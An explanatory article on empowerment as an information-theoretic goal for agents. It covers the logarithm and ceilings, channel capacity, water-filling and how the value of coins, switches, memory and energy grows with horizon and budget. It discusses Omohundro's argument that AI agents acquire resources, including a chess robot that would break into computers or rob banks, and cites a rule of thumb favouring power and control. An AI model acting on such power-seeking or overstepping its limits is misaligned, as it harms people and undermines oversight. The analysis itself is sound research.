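# Logarithmic saturation of empowerment and the incentive to acquire resources

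## What is empowerment, and why is it a logarithm with a ceiling?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how many distinguishable outcomes an agent could bring about from its current situation. The agent can be anything with a set of actions and a way to sense their results, such as an animal, a robot or a program. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005, and others have since used it as a goal for artificial agents that have no particular task. Such an agent, called an empowerment maximiser, chooses its actions to reach states where its empowerment is high.

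Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv arrived at the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether one quantity could stand in for the sugar around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. Their answer was options, since sugar gives the bacterium a longer life and so more places to go, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. Their companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, suggests as a rule of thumb that anyone who does not know what to do should choose the actions that lead to higher status and more power, money and control.

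The mathematics of empowerment seems to weaken the incentive to hoard resources. Empowerment is the logarithm of a count of outcomes, so each further outcome adds less than the one before, and in many settings it also has a ceiling. One might conclude that an empowerment maximiser would soon gain almost nothing from more matter, energy or money, while an agent whose utility rises by the same amount with every unit would go on collecting. Whether that is right depends on what is being counted and on what causes the ceiling.

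### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication supplies the mathematics. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a random variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. If X can take k values, its entropy is at most log₂ k, which it reaches when all k values are equally likely. This is because H(X) is the average of log₂(1/p(x)), and the average of 1/p(x) is k. Since a logarithm curves downward, the average of the logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, which is log₂ k.

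A second variable Y may carry information about X. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

It comes out the same in both directions, and it is zero when X and Y have nothing to do with each other.

Now let X be a signal that somebody sends and Y the signal that arrives. A channel is the rule p(y | x) that gives the probability of each output for each input. How much information gets through depends partly on the channel and partly on the sender, since someone who sends the same symbol every time transmits nothing even down a perfect wire. Channel capacity removes the dependence on the sender by taking the best case:

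C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Scarlett (2023) works through the simplest examples in *CS3236 Lecture Notes #4*. A noiseless binary channel has a capacity of 1 bit. If the channel flips each symbol with probability δ, the capacity falls to 1 − H₂(δ), where H₂(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The capacity is about 0.53 bits when δ = 0.1 and zero when δ = 0.5, because the output is then independent of the input. Capacity is also the limit on how fast messages can be sent over many uses of the channel with an arbitrarily small probability of error.

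### The definition of n-step empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv modelled an agent as if it were sending messages to itself. The actions are the signal, the agent's own later sensor reading is what arrives, and the world in between is the channel. Suppose the agent is in state s at time t and can perform any sequence of n actions, Aⁿ = (Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁). Its n-step empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

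where Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the last action. The number of steps, n, is the horizon. If the sensors show everything, Sₜ₊ₙ is simply the later state of the world.

Because the channel ends at the agent's own sensors, influence that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing to its empowerment. An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if it cannot perceive any difference between their results. If it can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart, it has 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues describe a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives any effect of the firing, even indirectly, this control does not count towards their empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, which gives an agent that maximises empowerment a built-in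 reason to avoid dying.

The action sequence in this definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes all n actions in advance and observes only the final state. A closed-loop version lets each action depend on what has happened so far. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the closed-loop version and measures information about the whole trajectory instead of its last state. Each change either raises empowerment or leaves it unchanged.

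### Having options and using them

The maximum in the definition is hypothetical. A state's empowerment is the most information that any mixture of action sequences could transmit from that state, even if the agent never uses that mixture. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, which measures how much information a given set of skills does carry into the future. A skill here is a way of behaving that the agent can commit to, such as "go left". Effective empowerment is the mutual information I(Z; S₊) between a skill Z, which the agent picks at random from its set, and a future state S₊. Potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state.

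The two objectives lead to quite different behaviour. In Ji and colleagues' example, a hiker can climb to a peak from which many trails lead down and stay there, or set off down one of the trails. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays, because it could do the most from there, while one that maximises effective empowerment goes down the mountain by a different route for each skill. Most algorithms that learn skills from mutual information maximise effective empowerment, as Ji and colleagues point out, though some designers of these algorithms don't specify which kind of empowerment they mean.

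An agent that maximises potential empowerment would resemble a person who keeps a high bank balance, while one that maximises effective empowerment would resemble a person who spends the money on visibly different things. The worry about hoarding concerns potential empowerment, which is what "empowerment" means from here on.

Empowerment scores states, so an agent also needs a rule for turning those scores into actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's later work includes a greedy controller, which at each step takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. Ji and colleagues instead have the agent maximise the sum of the empowerment of the states it passes through, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes each later step count for less. Under this rule, the agent adds the bits of a high-empowerment state to its total again at every step it stays there.

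### Why it is a logarithm

Take a deterministic world, one where each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading. Someone who knows the actions then has no uncertainty left about the outcome. So H(S | A) = 0 (dropping the time indices), and

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A) = H(S)

Let k be the number of different readings the agent can reach in n steps. H(S) is at most log₂ k, and some mixture of actions attains this: choose one action sequence for each of the k outcomes and give every chosen sequence the probability 1/k. Therefore

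Eₙ(s) = log₂ k

Salge and colleagues give essentially this proof. A second sequence that leads to the same reading doesn't increase k. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if the whole trajectory counts as the outcome, the formula stays the same, but k becomes the number of distinguishable trajectories.

With noise, the outcomes of different action sequences overlap, so researchers can't simply count them. They instead compute the capacity numerically, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which typically starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences and repeatedly shifts weight towards those whose results differ most from the rest. The answer still behaves like the logarithm of a count, because 2 to the power of the empowerment gives an effective number of outcomes. A two-position switch that misfires one time in ten has an empowerment of 0.53 bits, or only about 1.4 effective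 outcomes.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The two ways of writing mutual information give two upper limits. Write |A| for the number of actions available at each step and |S| for the number of possible sensor readings. On the action side, I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) cannot exceed the entropy of the action sequence. There are |A|ⁿ sequences, so that entropy is at most n log₂ |A|. On the sensor side, I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A) cannot exceed H(S), which is at most log₂ |S|. Together:

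Eₙ(s) ≤ min(n log₂ |A|, log₂ |S|)

These limits hold with or without noise, which only pushes the value further below them. They also apply to channels in general, not just to agents. TU Berlin's *Channel Capacity* lists both among the general properties of capacity, one for the input alphabet and one for the output alphabet.

In an early experiment, an agent's empowerment was limited by its sensor. Klyubin and colleagues put a simulated agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre and gave it a sensor with 16 possible readings, which indicated the rough direction of the source. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the set of up to ten moves that maximized four-step empowerment, where each move could cover at most four cells horizontally and four vertically.

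Near the source, the evolved agents reached 4 bits (log₂ 16) with only four different moves. From starting points farther out, they reached 2.807 bits (log₂ 7) because they could not travel far enough in four steps to change the bearing much. When the experimenters allowed longer jumps, the agents reached 4 bits from all six starting points. A 16-state sensor can carry at most 4 bits, so more or better moves could not increase empowerment further.

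The sensor-side limit is higher when the outcome is a whole trajectory, because n successive states can form up to |S|ⁿ different paths. The action-side limit does not change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give it as T log₂ |A|, where T is their symbol for the horizon.

### Five steps in a maze

The standard illustration, from Klyubin and colleagues, is a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent senses its own position. At each step it can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or do nothing, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. Everything is deterministic, so the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

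Over five steps the agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, which would give 11.61 bits of empowerment if each led to a different cell. The maze has only 100 cells, so the ceiling is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most cramped cell to 5.52 bits (about 46 reachable cells) in the best one.

Nearly all of the 3,125 sequences are redundant. A step east followed by a step west cancels out, north-then-east ends in the same place as east-then-north (walls permitting), and bumping into a wall has the same effect as waiting. On an infinite grid with no walls, an agent can reach only 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 61 cells (5.93 bits) in five steps. So even without walls, five steps would leave the agent at least 0.71 bits below the maze's ceiling. The walls, including the outer boundary, lower its empowerment by another 0.41 bits in the best cell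 and 2.47 bits in the most cramped one.

In the maze, the number of possible action sequences sets the ceiling at short horizons. At one step, the limit is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The best-placed cells reach it, while a dead end allows only two outcomes (stay or leave), which gives 1 bit. At two steps, action sequences still set the ceiling, at 4.64 bits. From three steps on, the number of cells sets it.

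The logarithm compresses the differences between cells. The best cell gives access to more than four times as many cells as the worst, but it has only 1.6 times the bits. An empowerment maximiser would still walk to the best cell, because the logarithm doesn't change the order of the cells, and only the order matters if moving carries no penalty.

### Slowing down and stopping

Empowerment is concave in the number of outcomes because it is a logarithm, so it rises ever more slowly as that number grows. It is bounded because the supply of actions or sensor readings is finite. The logarithm alone would not make empowerment level off, since log₂ k exceeds any given value when k is large enough.

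| Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Gain from one more outcome (bits) | Gain from doubling the outcomes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 0.0000014 | 1 |

The gain from each additional outcome shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Every doubling adds the same amount, so going from a million outcomes to two million adds exactly as much empowerment as going from ten to twenty.

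A quantity can also have a ceiling without growing logarithmically or slowing down as it approaches the ceiling. Someone who values each of the first hundred stamps in a collection equally, and has no use for any more, has the same incentive to collect each stamp up to the hundredth and then stops. This is much closer to what people have in mind when they expect an agent to be satisfied.

Worlds where empowerment is concave but has no ceiling are easy to find. The infinite grid never runs out of cells, so empowerment there keeps rising as the horizon lengthens, though only logarithmically. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) observe the same logarithmic growth for grid worlds in general in *Keep Your Options Open*.

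Continuous worlds are the more important case because they include robots and most physical simulations. A position on a line can take infinitely many values, and an agent with a perfect sensor could tell all of them apart. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore adds random noise to the agent's sensor, which keeps the channel capacity finite.

A channel's capacity can be finite at every power level and still have no ceiling. The textbook capacity of a single channel with Gaussian noise is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the power of the signal and N that of the noise. A P/N ratio of 3 gives 1 bit, 15 gives 2 bits and 63 gives 3 bits. Each further bit takes roughly four times the power, but capacity keeps growing as long as P does. It has a ceiling only if something outside the formula limits P.

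Ji and colleagues prove a more extreme result. For any number of skills, there is a continuous world in which the agent has that many distinct skills and all of them end within an arbitrarily small region. Empowerment can therefore grow without bound even though all the skills lead to approximately the same position. This has opposing implications for hoarding. The ceiling depends on the chosen model's list of states, sensor and noise, and disappears if the model has no such limits. But high empowerment also need not involve much of anything physical.

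### Linear utility and the argument from usefulness

An agent with linear utility, such as one whose utility is the number of coins it owns, values the millionth coin as much as the first. By contrast, an empowerment maximiser would gain 1 bit from its second coin and between one and two millionths of a bit from its millionth, if it had one distinguishable outcome per coin. The linear agent would therefore give up far more for the millionth coin, though both agents would take it if it were free. The assumption of one outcome per coin matters a great deal, because outcomes need not be proportional to resources. For example, ten separate switches have 1,024 joint settings.

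That last point matters because the best-known argument about artificial agents and resources does not rely on linear utility. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) describes "drives" that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of them is to acquire resources.

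Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so he argues that it will form the subgoals of getting more of both. Nothing in its utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to do so. He generalises that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually allows a better outcome. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and claims that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

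This argument is informal and depends a good deal on the words "most" and "almost all". But its central premise is easy to satisfy, because it requires only that more resources make an even slightly better outcome possible. A utility that rises ever more slowly satisfies the premise as well as a straight line does, as long as it is still rising, but one that has reached its ceiling gives no such reason for further growth.

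Resources are useful to the chess robot because they help it win games. An empowerment maximiser needs no such goal for resources to be useful. It maximises its options, so a resource that adds even one distinguishable outcome within the horizon raises its score directly.

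## How fast does empowerment grow as an agent gains resources?

Extra resources change an agent's empowerment only through the outcomes they make possible. Taking the logarithm of the number of outcomes slows growth, but that number may grow fast enough to offset the slowing. An agent with ten identical coins can end up with zero to ten of them, which is 11 outcomes, while ten light switches allow 1,024 combinations of on and off.

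Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* used relays (electrically operated switches) to explain why it measured information with a logarithm. Adding one relay to a group doubles the number of possible states, which adds 1 bit of capacity. N relays therefore have 2ᴺ states and can store N bits, and two punched cards can store twice as much as one. The logarithm suited engineers because it made capacity proportional to the amount of equipment. For resources like these, an empowerment maximiser has the same constant incentive to acquire more as an agent with linear utility.

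### When the marginal gain shrinks

Suppose an agent with N units of a resource can reach f(N) distinguishable outcomes, and its horizon is long enough for it to reach any of them. Without noise, its empowerment is log₂ f(N), so one more unit adds

log₂ f(N + 1) − log₂ f(N) = log₂ [f(N + 1) / f(N)]

The marginal gain therefore depends on the factor by which the new unit multiplies the outcomes. If that factor falls as N grows, the marginal gain shrinks. In symbols, f(N + 1)/f(N) ≤ f(N)/f(N − 1), which is the same as

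f(N)² ≥ f(N − 1) · f(N + 1)

Empowerment is concave in a resource exactly when the logarithm of the number of outcomes is concave in that resource. Mathematicians call such a count log-concave.

The number of outcomes can grow at an increasing rate and still be log-concave. If f(N) = N¹⁰, doubling the resource multiplies the number of outcomes by 1,024, but each additional unit multiplies it by a smaller factor than the one before, so empowerment, which is 10 log₂ N, grows more and more slowly. Empowerment grows linearly if that factor is constant, as with the switches, and at an increasing rate if the factor rises with each unit.

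Noise does not necessarily change the shape of the curve. The capacities of independent channels add up, so if a thousand switches each misfire one time in ten, every switch adds the same 0.531 bits, and their joint empowerment is 531 bits instead of 1,000.

### Coins, goods, switches and orderings

Four simple cases cover most of the possibilities. Each applies only if the agent has time to reach every outcome. For example, an agent that can flip one switch per step can't make full use of a thousand switches in ten steps.

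Suppose an agent has N coins of one kind and can only keep them or give them away. It can finish with any number from 0 to N, so there are N + 1 outcomes and its empowerment is log₂(N + 1) bits. Going from 10 coins to 20 adds 0.9 bits.

Now suppose the agent can spend its N coins on k kinds of goods, each priced at one coin, and keep whatever it doesn't spend. With two coins and two kinds of goods, say apples and nails, there are six possible outcomes: nothing bought, one apple, one nail, two apples, two nails, or one of each. In general, each outcome matches exactly one arrangement of N coins and k dividers in a row. The coins before the first divider go on the first good, those between the first and second dividers go on the second good, and so on, while the agent keeps the coins after the last divider. The number of outcomes is therefore C(N + k, k), the number of ways to choose positions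 for the k dividers out of N + k.

The next coin then adds log₂(1 + k/(N + 1)) bits. With 100 kinds of goods, the first coin adds 6.66 bits, the hundredth adds exactly 1 bit, and the millionth adds 0.00014 bits. The marginal gain always shrinks, but having more kinds of goods greatly delays the decline. Going from 10 coins to 20 adds 7.3 bits with 10 kinds of goods and 29 bits with 100 kinds. Once the agent has far more coins than there are kinds of goods, each doubling of its money adds about k bits.

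In the third case, N independent switches have 2ᴺ joint settings and give the agent N bits of empowerment, so each switch adds 1 bit no matter how many the agent already has.

Finally, suppose the agent can put N distinct objects, such as books on a shelf, in any order. The first position can hold any of the N books, the next any of the remaining N − 1, and so on down to 1, which gives N! orders. Another book can go into any of N + 1 places among the books already there, so it adds log₂(N + 1) bits. Ten books give 21.8 bits and twenty give 61.1, so the second ten add almost twice as much as the first.

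| Resource | Outcomes with N units | Bits with 10 units | Bits with 20 units | Gain from the 11th unit (bits) | Gain from the 21st unit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of one kind | N + 1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Coins to spend on 10 kinds of goods | C(N + 10, 10) | 17.5 | 24.8 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Coins to spend on 100 kinds of goods | C(N + 100, 100) | 45.4 | 74.6 | 3.33 | 2.53 |
| Independent switches | 2ᴺ | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
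| Distinct objects in any order | N! | 21.8 | 61.1 | 3.46 | 4.39 |

The table shows that concavity is a poor guide to how much an agent would want another unit of a resource at a given moment. When coins can buy 100 kinds of goods, each new coin adds less empowerment than the last, while each new switch adds the same amount. Yet the 21st coin adds two and a half times as much as the 21st switch, and a new switch adds more than a new coin only after the agent has 100 coins.

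Whether resources are interchangeable or configurable also depends on what the agent perceives. If its only sensor is a meter that shows how many switches are on, ten switches give 11 outcomes, just as ten coins do. Resources are configurable if the agent can set each unit separately and later tell which unit it set, and interchangeable otherwise.

### Energy over a noisy channel

The distinguishable results that energy allows are harder to count, because a motor can push with any force up to some maximum, and how many of those forces lead to different results depends on the amount of noise. The standard model is a channel that adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to whatever the agent sends. *Capacity of wireless channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Fundamentals of Wireless Communication*, derives this channel's capacity with a geometric argument that also explains where energy fits among the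 four cases.

Suppose the agent uses the channel n times with average power P, and the noise has power σ². The n received values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and almost all such points lie within a ball of radius √(n(P + σ²)). Noise spreads each intended signal over a smaller ball of radius √(nσ²). Two signals are reliably distinguishable if their small balls don't overlap, so the number of distinguishable signals is about the number of small balls that fit into the large one. The ratio of the volumes is

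(1 + P/σ²)ⁿᐟ²

Taking the logarithm of the volume formula and dividing by the number of uses, n, gives the capacity of ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits per use. In the volume formula, the power P is in the base and n is in the exponent. The number of outcomes therefore grows only polynomially with P when n is fixed, whereas each additional independent use at the same power multiplies the number of outcomes by the same factor.

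For a signal that varies continuously in time, the number of independent uses per second depends on the bandwidth W, the range of frequencies the signal can occupy, measured in hertz. If N₀ is the noise power per hertz, the capacity in bits per second is

C = W log₂(1 + P/(N₀W))

The value of extra power depends on how much bandwidth there is to spread it over. Take N₀ = 1 and double the power from 1,000 to 2,000. With a bandwidth of 1 hertz, capacity rises from 9.97 to 10.97 bits per second, a gain of one bit. With a bandwidth of a million hertz, it rises from 1,442 to 2,883, so doubling the power almost doubles the capacity. In the limit of unlimited bandwidth, the formula becomes

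C = P/(N₀ ln 2)

which is linear in power. Engineers call a system power-limited when it is close to this line and bandwidth-limited when bandwidth is scarce and capacity grows only logarithmically with power.

Adding bandwidth without adding power also brings diminishing returns. The textbook plots the capacity of a channel with P/N₀ fixed at a million. Capacity is 1 megabit per second at 1 megahertz, 1.32 at 5 megahertz and 1.42 at 30 megahertz, and it never exceeds about 1.44. An agent that kept buying only bandwidth would soon gain almost nothing from it, because the same power would be spread over a wider band. But doubling both P and W in the formula doubles C. An agent that can buy both at fixed prices, and splits its money between them in the best proportion, therefore gets twice the capacity for twice the money at any scale.

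Time can replace bandwidth. An agent with one narrow channel and a fixed store of energy can transmit slowly at low power, which brings the energy needed per bit down towards a minimum of N₀ ln 2. Its bits are then nearly proportional to its stored energy, at the cost of a long delay. (These capacities count as empowerment only if the agent's sensors record the whole incoming signal over the horizon and not just its last value.)

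### Dividing power among channels

A robot with several motors has several channels at once, and some respond to its effort better than others. Researchers often treat such robots as Gaussian channels to keep the calculation feasible. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so an exact calculation for a noisy world soon becomes infeasible.

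Salge and colleagues describe the approximation step by step. Near the agent's current state, they replace the world with a linear one, in which the sensor readings equal a matrix times the actions, plus Gaussian noise. They also limit the average power of the actions to some value P. Without that limit, the agent could make its actions so large that all of them would be distinguishable despite the noise, and its empowerment would be infinite. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, then splits the problem into independent channels. Each is a particular mixture of actions that moves a particular mixture of sensor readings. If channel i has a strength of gᵢ and receives power pᵢ, empowerment is

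E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢpᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, use the same formula but train a neural network to learn the matrix from experience, so that nobody has to supply the equations of motion. They also give the solution explicitly. Each channel receives

pᵢ = max(L − 1/gᵢ, 0)

where the agent chooses L so that the powers add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling, because L behaves like the water level in a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor under channel i has a height of 1/gᵢ, which is low for a strong channel and high for a weak one. Water poured in collects over the lowest part first.

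If three channels have floors at heights of 1, 3 and 7, the agent should put its first 2 units of power into the strongest channel, which gives 0.79 bits. The water level is then 3, and a little more power adds the same amount of information in either of the first two channels, so the agent starts to fill both. The third channel gets nothing until the agent has 10 units. At that point the strongest channel has 6 units and the second has 4, for a total of 2.01 bits. The strongest channel alone would give 1.73 bits with the same 10 units.

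A small extra amount of power is worth about 0.72/L bits per unit, where L is the water level, however many channels are open. Salge and colleagues compare this to diminishing returns, and the comparison is apt because L rises as the agent adds power. But L rises more slowly when more channels share the power. In the example, the first unit of power raises L by 1, while a unit added after all three channels have opened raises it by a third.

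An agent could gain more empowerment by acquiring more channels, and the gain can be very large. Suppose it has 100 units of power to divide among identical channels, each with a strength of 1. One channel gives 3.3 bits, ten give 17.3, a hundred give 50 and a thousand give 68.8. As the agent adds more channels, the total approaches 72.1 bits. An agent with a hundred channels gets 79.2 bits if it doubles only its power, and 100 bits if it doubles its channels as well.

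Whether an empowerment maximiser would do any of this depends on what its designers allow it to change. In the models of Salge, Zhao and their colleagues, the power limit P is fixed, so the agent can't raise it by moving somewhere else. Changing P by hand changes the agent's behaviour. When Salge and colleagues controlled a simulated pendulum by maximising empowerment, it usually swung up and balanced, but with other power limits and time steps it could swing back and forth or rest at the bottom. They limited average squared action because this makes the mathematics tractable, and they suggest that other limits would suit real robots better. Water-filling is still the usual method, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses it too.

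The original definition of empowerment already allowed for agents acquiring new channels. Klyubin and colleagues distinguish two ways to raise empowerment: moving to a better part of the world and changing one's sensors and actuators. They add that if sensors take resources to run, an animal with eyes that lives in total darkness would be better off without them, unless it could produce a flash it could see. New hardware therefore has value only where it connects to something the agent can affect and perceive.

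An agent may need the same connection to the world for both learning and acting. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that when information flowing in and influence flowing out share a finite interface, their total cannot exceed its capacity. An agent that uses the interface for control therefore has less capacity left for gathering evidence. It can avoid this trade-off by widening the interface or giving each direction its own channel, but either usually takes more hardware.

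### Budgets in definitions of empowerment

Two definitions of empowerment from 2026 include the cost of actions. They treat the budget differently, which affects whether the marginal gain in empowerment shrinks.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, want to compare how efficiently different machines turn energy into control. They define a cost-constrained empowerment curve:

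E(B) = max I(A; S), over all mixtures of action sequences with an average cost of at most B joules

As before, A is the action sequence and S is the later sensor reading. The energy counted should normally include computing, sensing and communication as well as movement. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting the whole curve and its slope, which is the marginal gain in bits per joule. A single ratio of bits to joules can mislead because it is sensitive to how one treats actions that use little or no energy. Their only worked example is about how efficiently language models learn, so they don't show the curve for an actual robot.

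The curve's general shape, however, follows from the definition. Suppose one plan uses 10 joules on average and another uses 20. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them uses 15 on average. Mutual information is concave in the probabilities of the actions, so the mixture carries at least as much information as the two plans do on average. As long as the channel stays the same, each extra joule therefore adds the same amount of empowerment as the last or less.

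This is consistent with the book example, where the marginal gain rises. Each new book changes the channel by making new actions possible, while the curve describes how much energy an agent can spend on actions it already has.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, replaces the average with a strict limit. Each action a has a cost c(a), and the agent's state includes a ledger r(s), which records how much it has available. A sequence of actions counts only if the agent could pay for all of it from the initial ledger:

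c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ r(s)

Tsiokos calls the capacity of this restricted channel feasible empowerment. Feasible empowerment gives an agent a direct reason to prefer states where it has more to spend, because a larger ledger can add action sequences and never removes any.

Under a strict limit on cost, empowerment can jump at a threshold. Suppose an agent can wait for free or launch a rocket for 10 coins. With 9 coins its feasible empowerment is zero, and with 10 it is 1 bit. If the limit applied only to the average cost, the agent would have 0.47 bits with one coin, because it could launch one time in ten, and 1 bit with five coins. Real agents often face strict limits, since a shop won't usually sell a tenth of a machine. An agent just below a threshold therefore has an especially strong incentive to acquire a little more.

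Tsiokos tested the definition in a small simulated world where an agent moves left or right around a ring, can suffer damage, and can pay for repairs. In one experiment, he tested 64 combinations of damage risk and repair price. Median feasible empowerment over two steps ranged from 0 to 2.32 bits, with the upper value equivalent to five distinguishable positions. It was zero where damage was likely and the agent couldn't afford repairs, because Tsiokos assigns zero empowerment when there is no state in which the agent can be sure of staying intact. He varied the price rather than the agent's wealth, but a price that is too high rules out the same repairs as a budget that is too small.

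In another of his results, median empowerment fell from 1.66 to 0.79 bits when he removed the costs. This looks paradoxical, because allowing more action sequences from the same state can never lower capacity. Removing the costs must also have changed either the dynamics of the world or the set of states included in the median, so the comparison doesn't measure how a bigger budget affects empowerment.

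The definition also ignores income. If an agent has one coin and could earn two more and then spend all three, the definition doesn't count the purchase, because the agent couldn't have paid for it at the start. Tsiokos acknowledges that the rule can give a higher or lower result than a stricter step-by-step accounting would, and he doesn't claim that his ledger represents any particular physical resource.

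How quickly feasible empowerment grows with the budget depends on how one counts outcomes. Shannon solved an equivalent problem for telegraphs, whose dots and dashes take different lengths of time. He showed that the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the total time, so its logarithm grows linearly. The same reasoning applies to actions with different prices. If one action costs 1 coin and another costs 2, there are 89 different sequences that use up exactly 10 coins (6.5 bits) and 10,946 that use up exactly 20 (13.4 bits). Each further coin adds about 0.69 bits indefinitely.

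This linear growth requires every sequence to have a distinguishable result. In the ring world, many sequences end at the same position, so a larger budget soon stops adding new positions. For the shopper with 10 kinds of goods, going from 10 coins to 20 adds 7.3 bits if only the final collection of goods matters. But if the shopper can later tell in which order it bought the goods and spends every coin, it has 10¹⁰ possible histories with 10 coins and 10²⁰ with 20, so the first ten coins and the second ten each add 33.2 bits.

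Some models give objects value without a ledger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi in a 5-by-5 grid and found values from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Central cells usually scored higher than corners, but a waiting passenger raised empowerment in the passenger's cell and in cells up to two steps away, because the taxi could pick the passenger up. With a passenger on board, empowerment rose in the same way at and around the destination. This increase was larger, partly because completing a delivery sent the taxi back to the centre of the grid. The taxi never carries more than one passenger, so the example illustrates how much a first object can add to empowerment, but not how much later ones would add.

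### Money, memory, machines and energy

Computer memory is the closest real counterpart to the switches. Each additional cell doubles the number of patterns that the memory can hold, so a gigabyte (8 billion cells) gives 8 billion bits of empowerment to an agent that can write every cell and read it back within its horizon. A second gigabyte adds the same amount. Oddly, an agent seeking empowerment that could only count its coins would value a second billion coins no more than a single blank memory cell, because each would add 1 bit.

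Machines can resemble any of these cases. If a hundred identical pumps fill one tank and the agent cares only about how many are running, they are like coins. If it can set and observe each pump separately, they are like switches. If it can arrange different machines in any order along a production line, and the order affects the product, they are like the books. Empowerment grows even faster if the agent can connect machines in pairs and switch each connection on or off independently. Ten machines have 45 possible connections and twenty have 190, so doubling the number of machines more than quadruples the bits.

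Stored energy behaves like coins if the agent can only use some of it up and read the gauge. If the energy powers a single noisy actuator, empowerment grows logarithmically with energy once the signal is well above the noise. If the agent can spread the energy across many actuators or use it slowly over a long time, the growth is close to linear.

Which of these cases applies to money depends on what it can buy. For an agent on a desert island, coins are just identical discs. In a shop, the agent can exchange them for combinations of goods, and a richer agent may be able to afford more kinds. If 10 coens give access to 10 kinds of goods and 20 coins to 20 kinds, all at one coin each, empowerment rises from 17.5 to 37.0 bits. The second ten coins then add slightly more than the first ten did, whereas they would add only 7.3 bits if the range stayed at 10 kinds.

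Now suppose the shop sells memory cells at one coin each. An agent with N coins can buy up to N cells and write any pattern into them, which gives 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1 outcomes, or almost exactly N + 1 bits of empowerment. Ten coins give about 11 bits, and twenty give about 21. The agent has this empowerment before it buys anything, as long as it has time to buy and write the cells within the horizon. In that case, its unspent coins give it about one bit more than the memory they could buy.

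This holds only if the price of memory stays the same. If each memory cell costs one coin more than the last, 10,000 coins buy 140 cells and 20,000 coins buy 199, so the second 10,000 coins add only 59. Each cell still adds one bit, but the marginal gain from money shrinks because each cell costs more, not because of the logarithm.

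## How does the length of the horizon change the value of resources?

A gigabyte of blank memory gives an agent billions of bits of empowerment only if the agent has time to write to it. The horizon, n, therefore affects the value of every resource, and a longer horizon makes some resources far more valuable and others almost worthless.

### Position on an open grid and in a closed room

The simplest case is an agent that owns nothing and can only move around. If it moves as in the maze, but on an open grid, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. A hundred steps give it 20,201 cells, or 14.3 bits. The number of action sequences grows much faster. If every sequence of a hundred steps ended in a different place, the agent would have 232 bits. Because the number of cells grows roughly with the square of the horizon, doubling a long horizon adds about 2 bits, and the 101st step adds only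 0.03.

Now put the agent in a closed room of 10 by 10 cells with no walls inside it.

| Horizon (steps) | Open grid (bits) | Centre of the room (bits) | Corner of the room (bits) | Advantage of the centre (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 5.93 | 5.88 | 4.39 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 6.64 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 18 | 9.42 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
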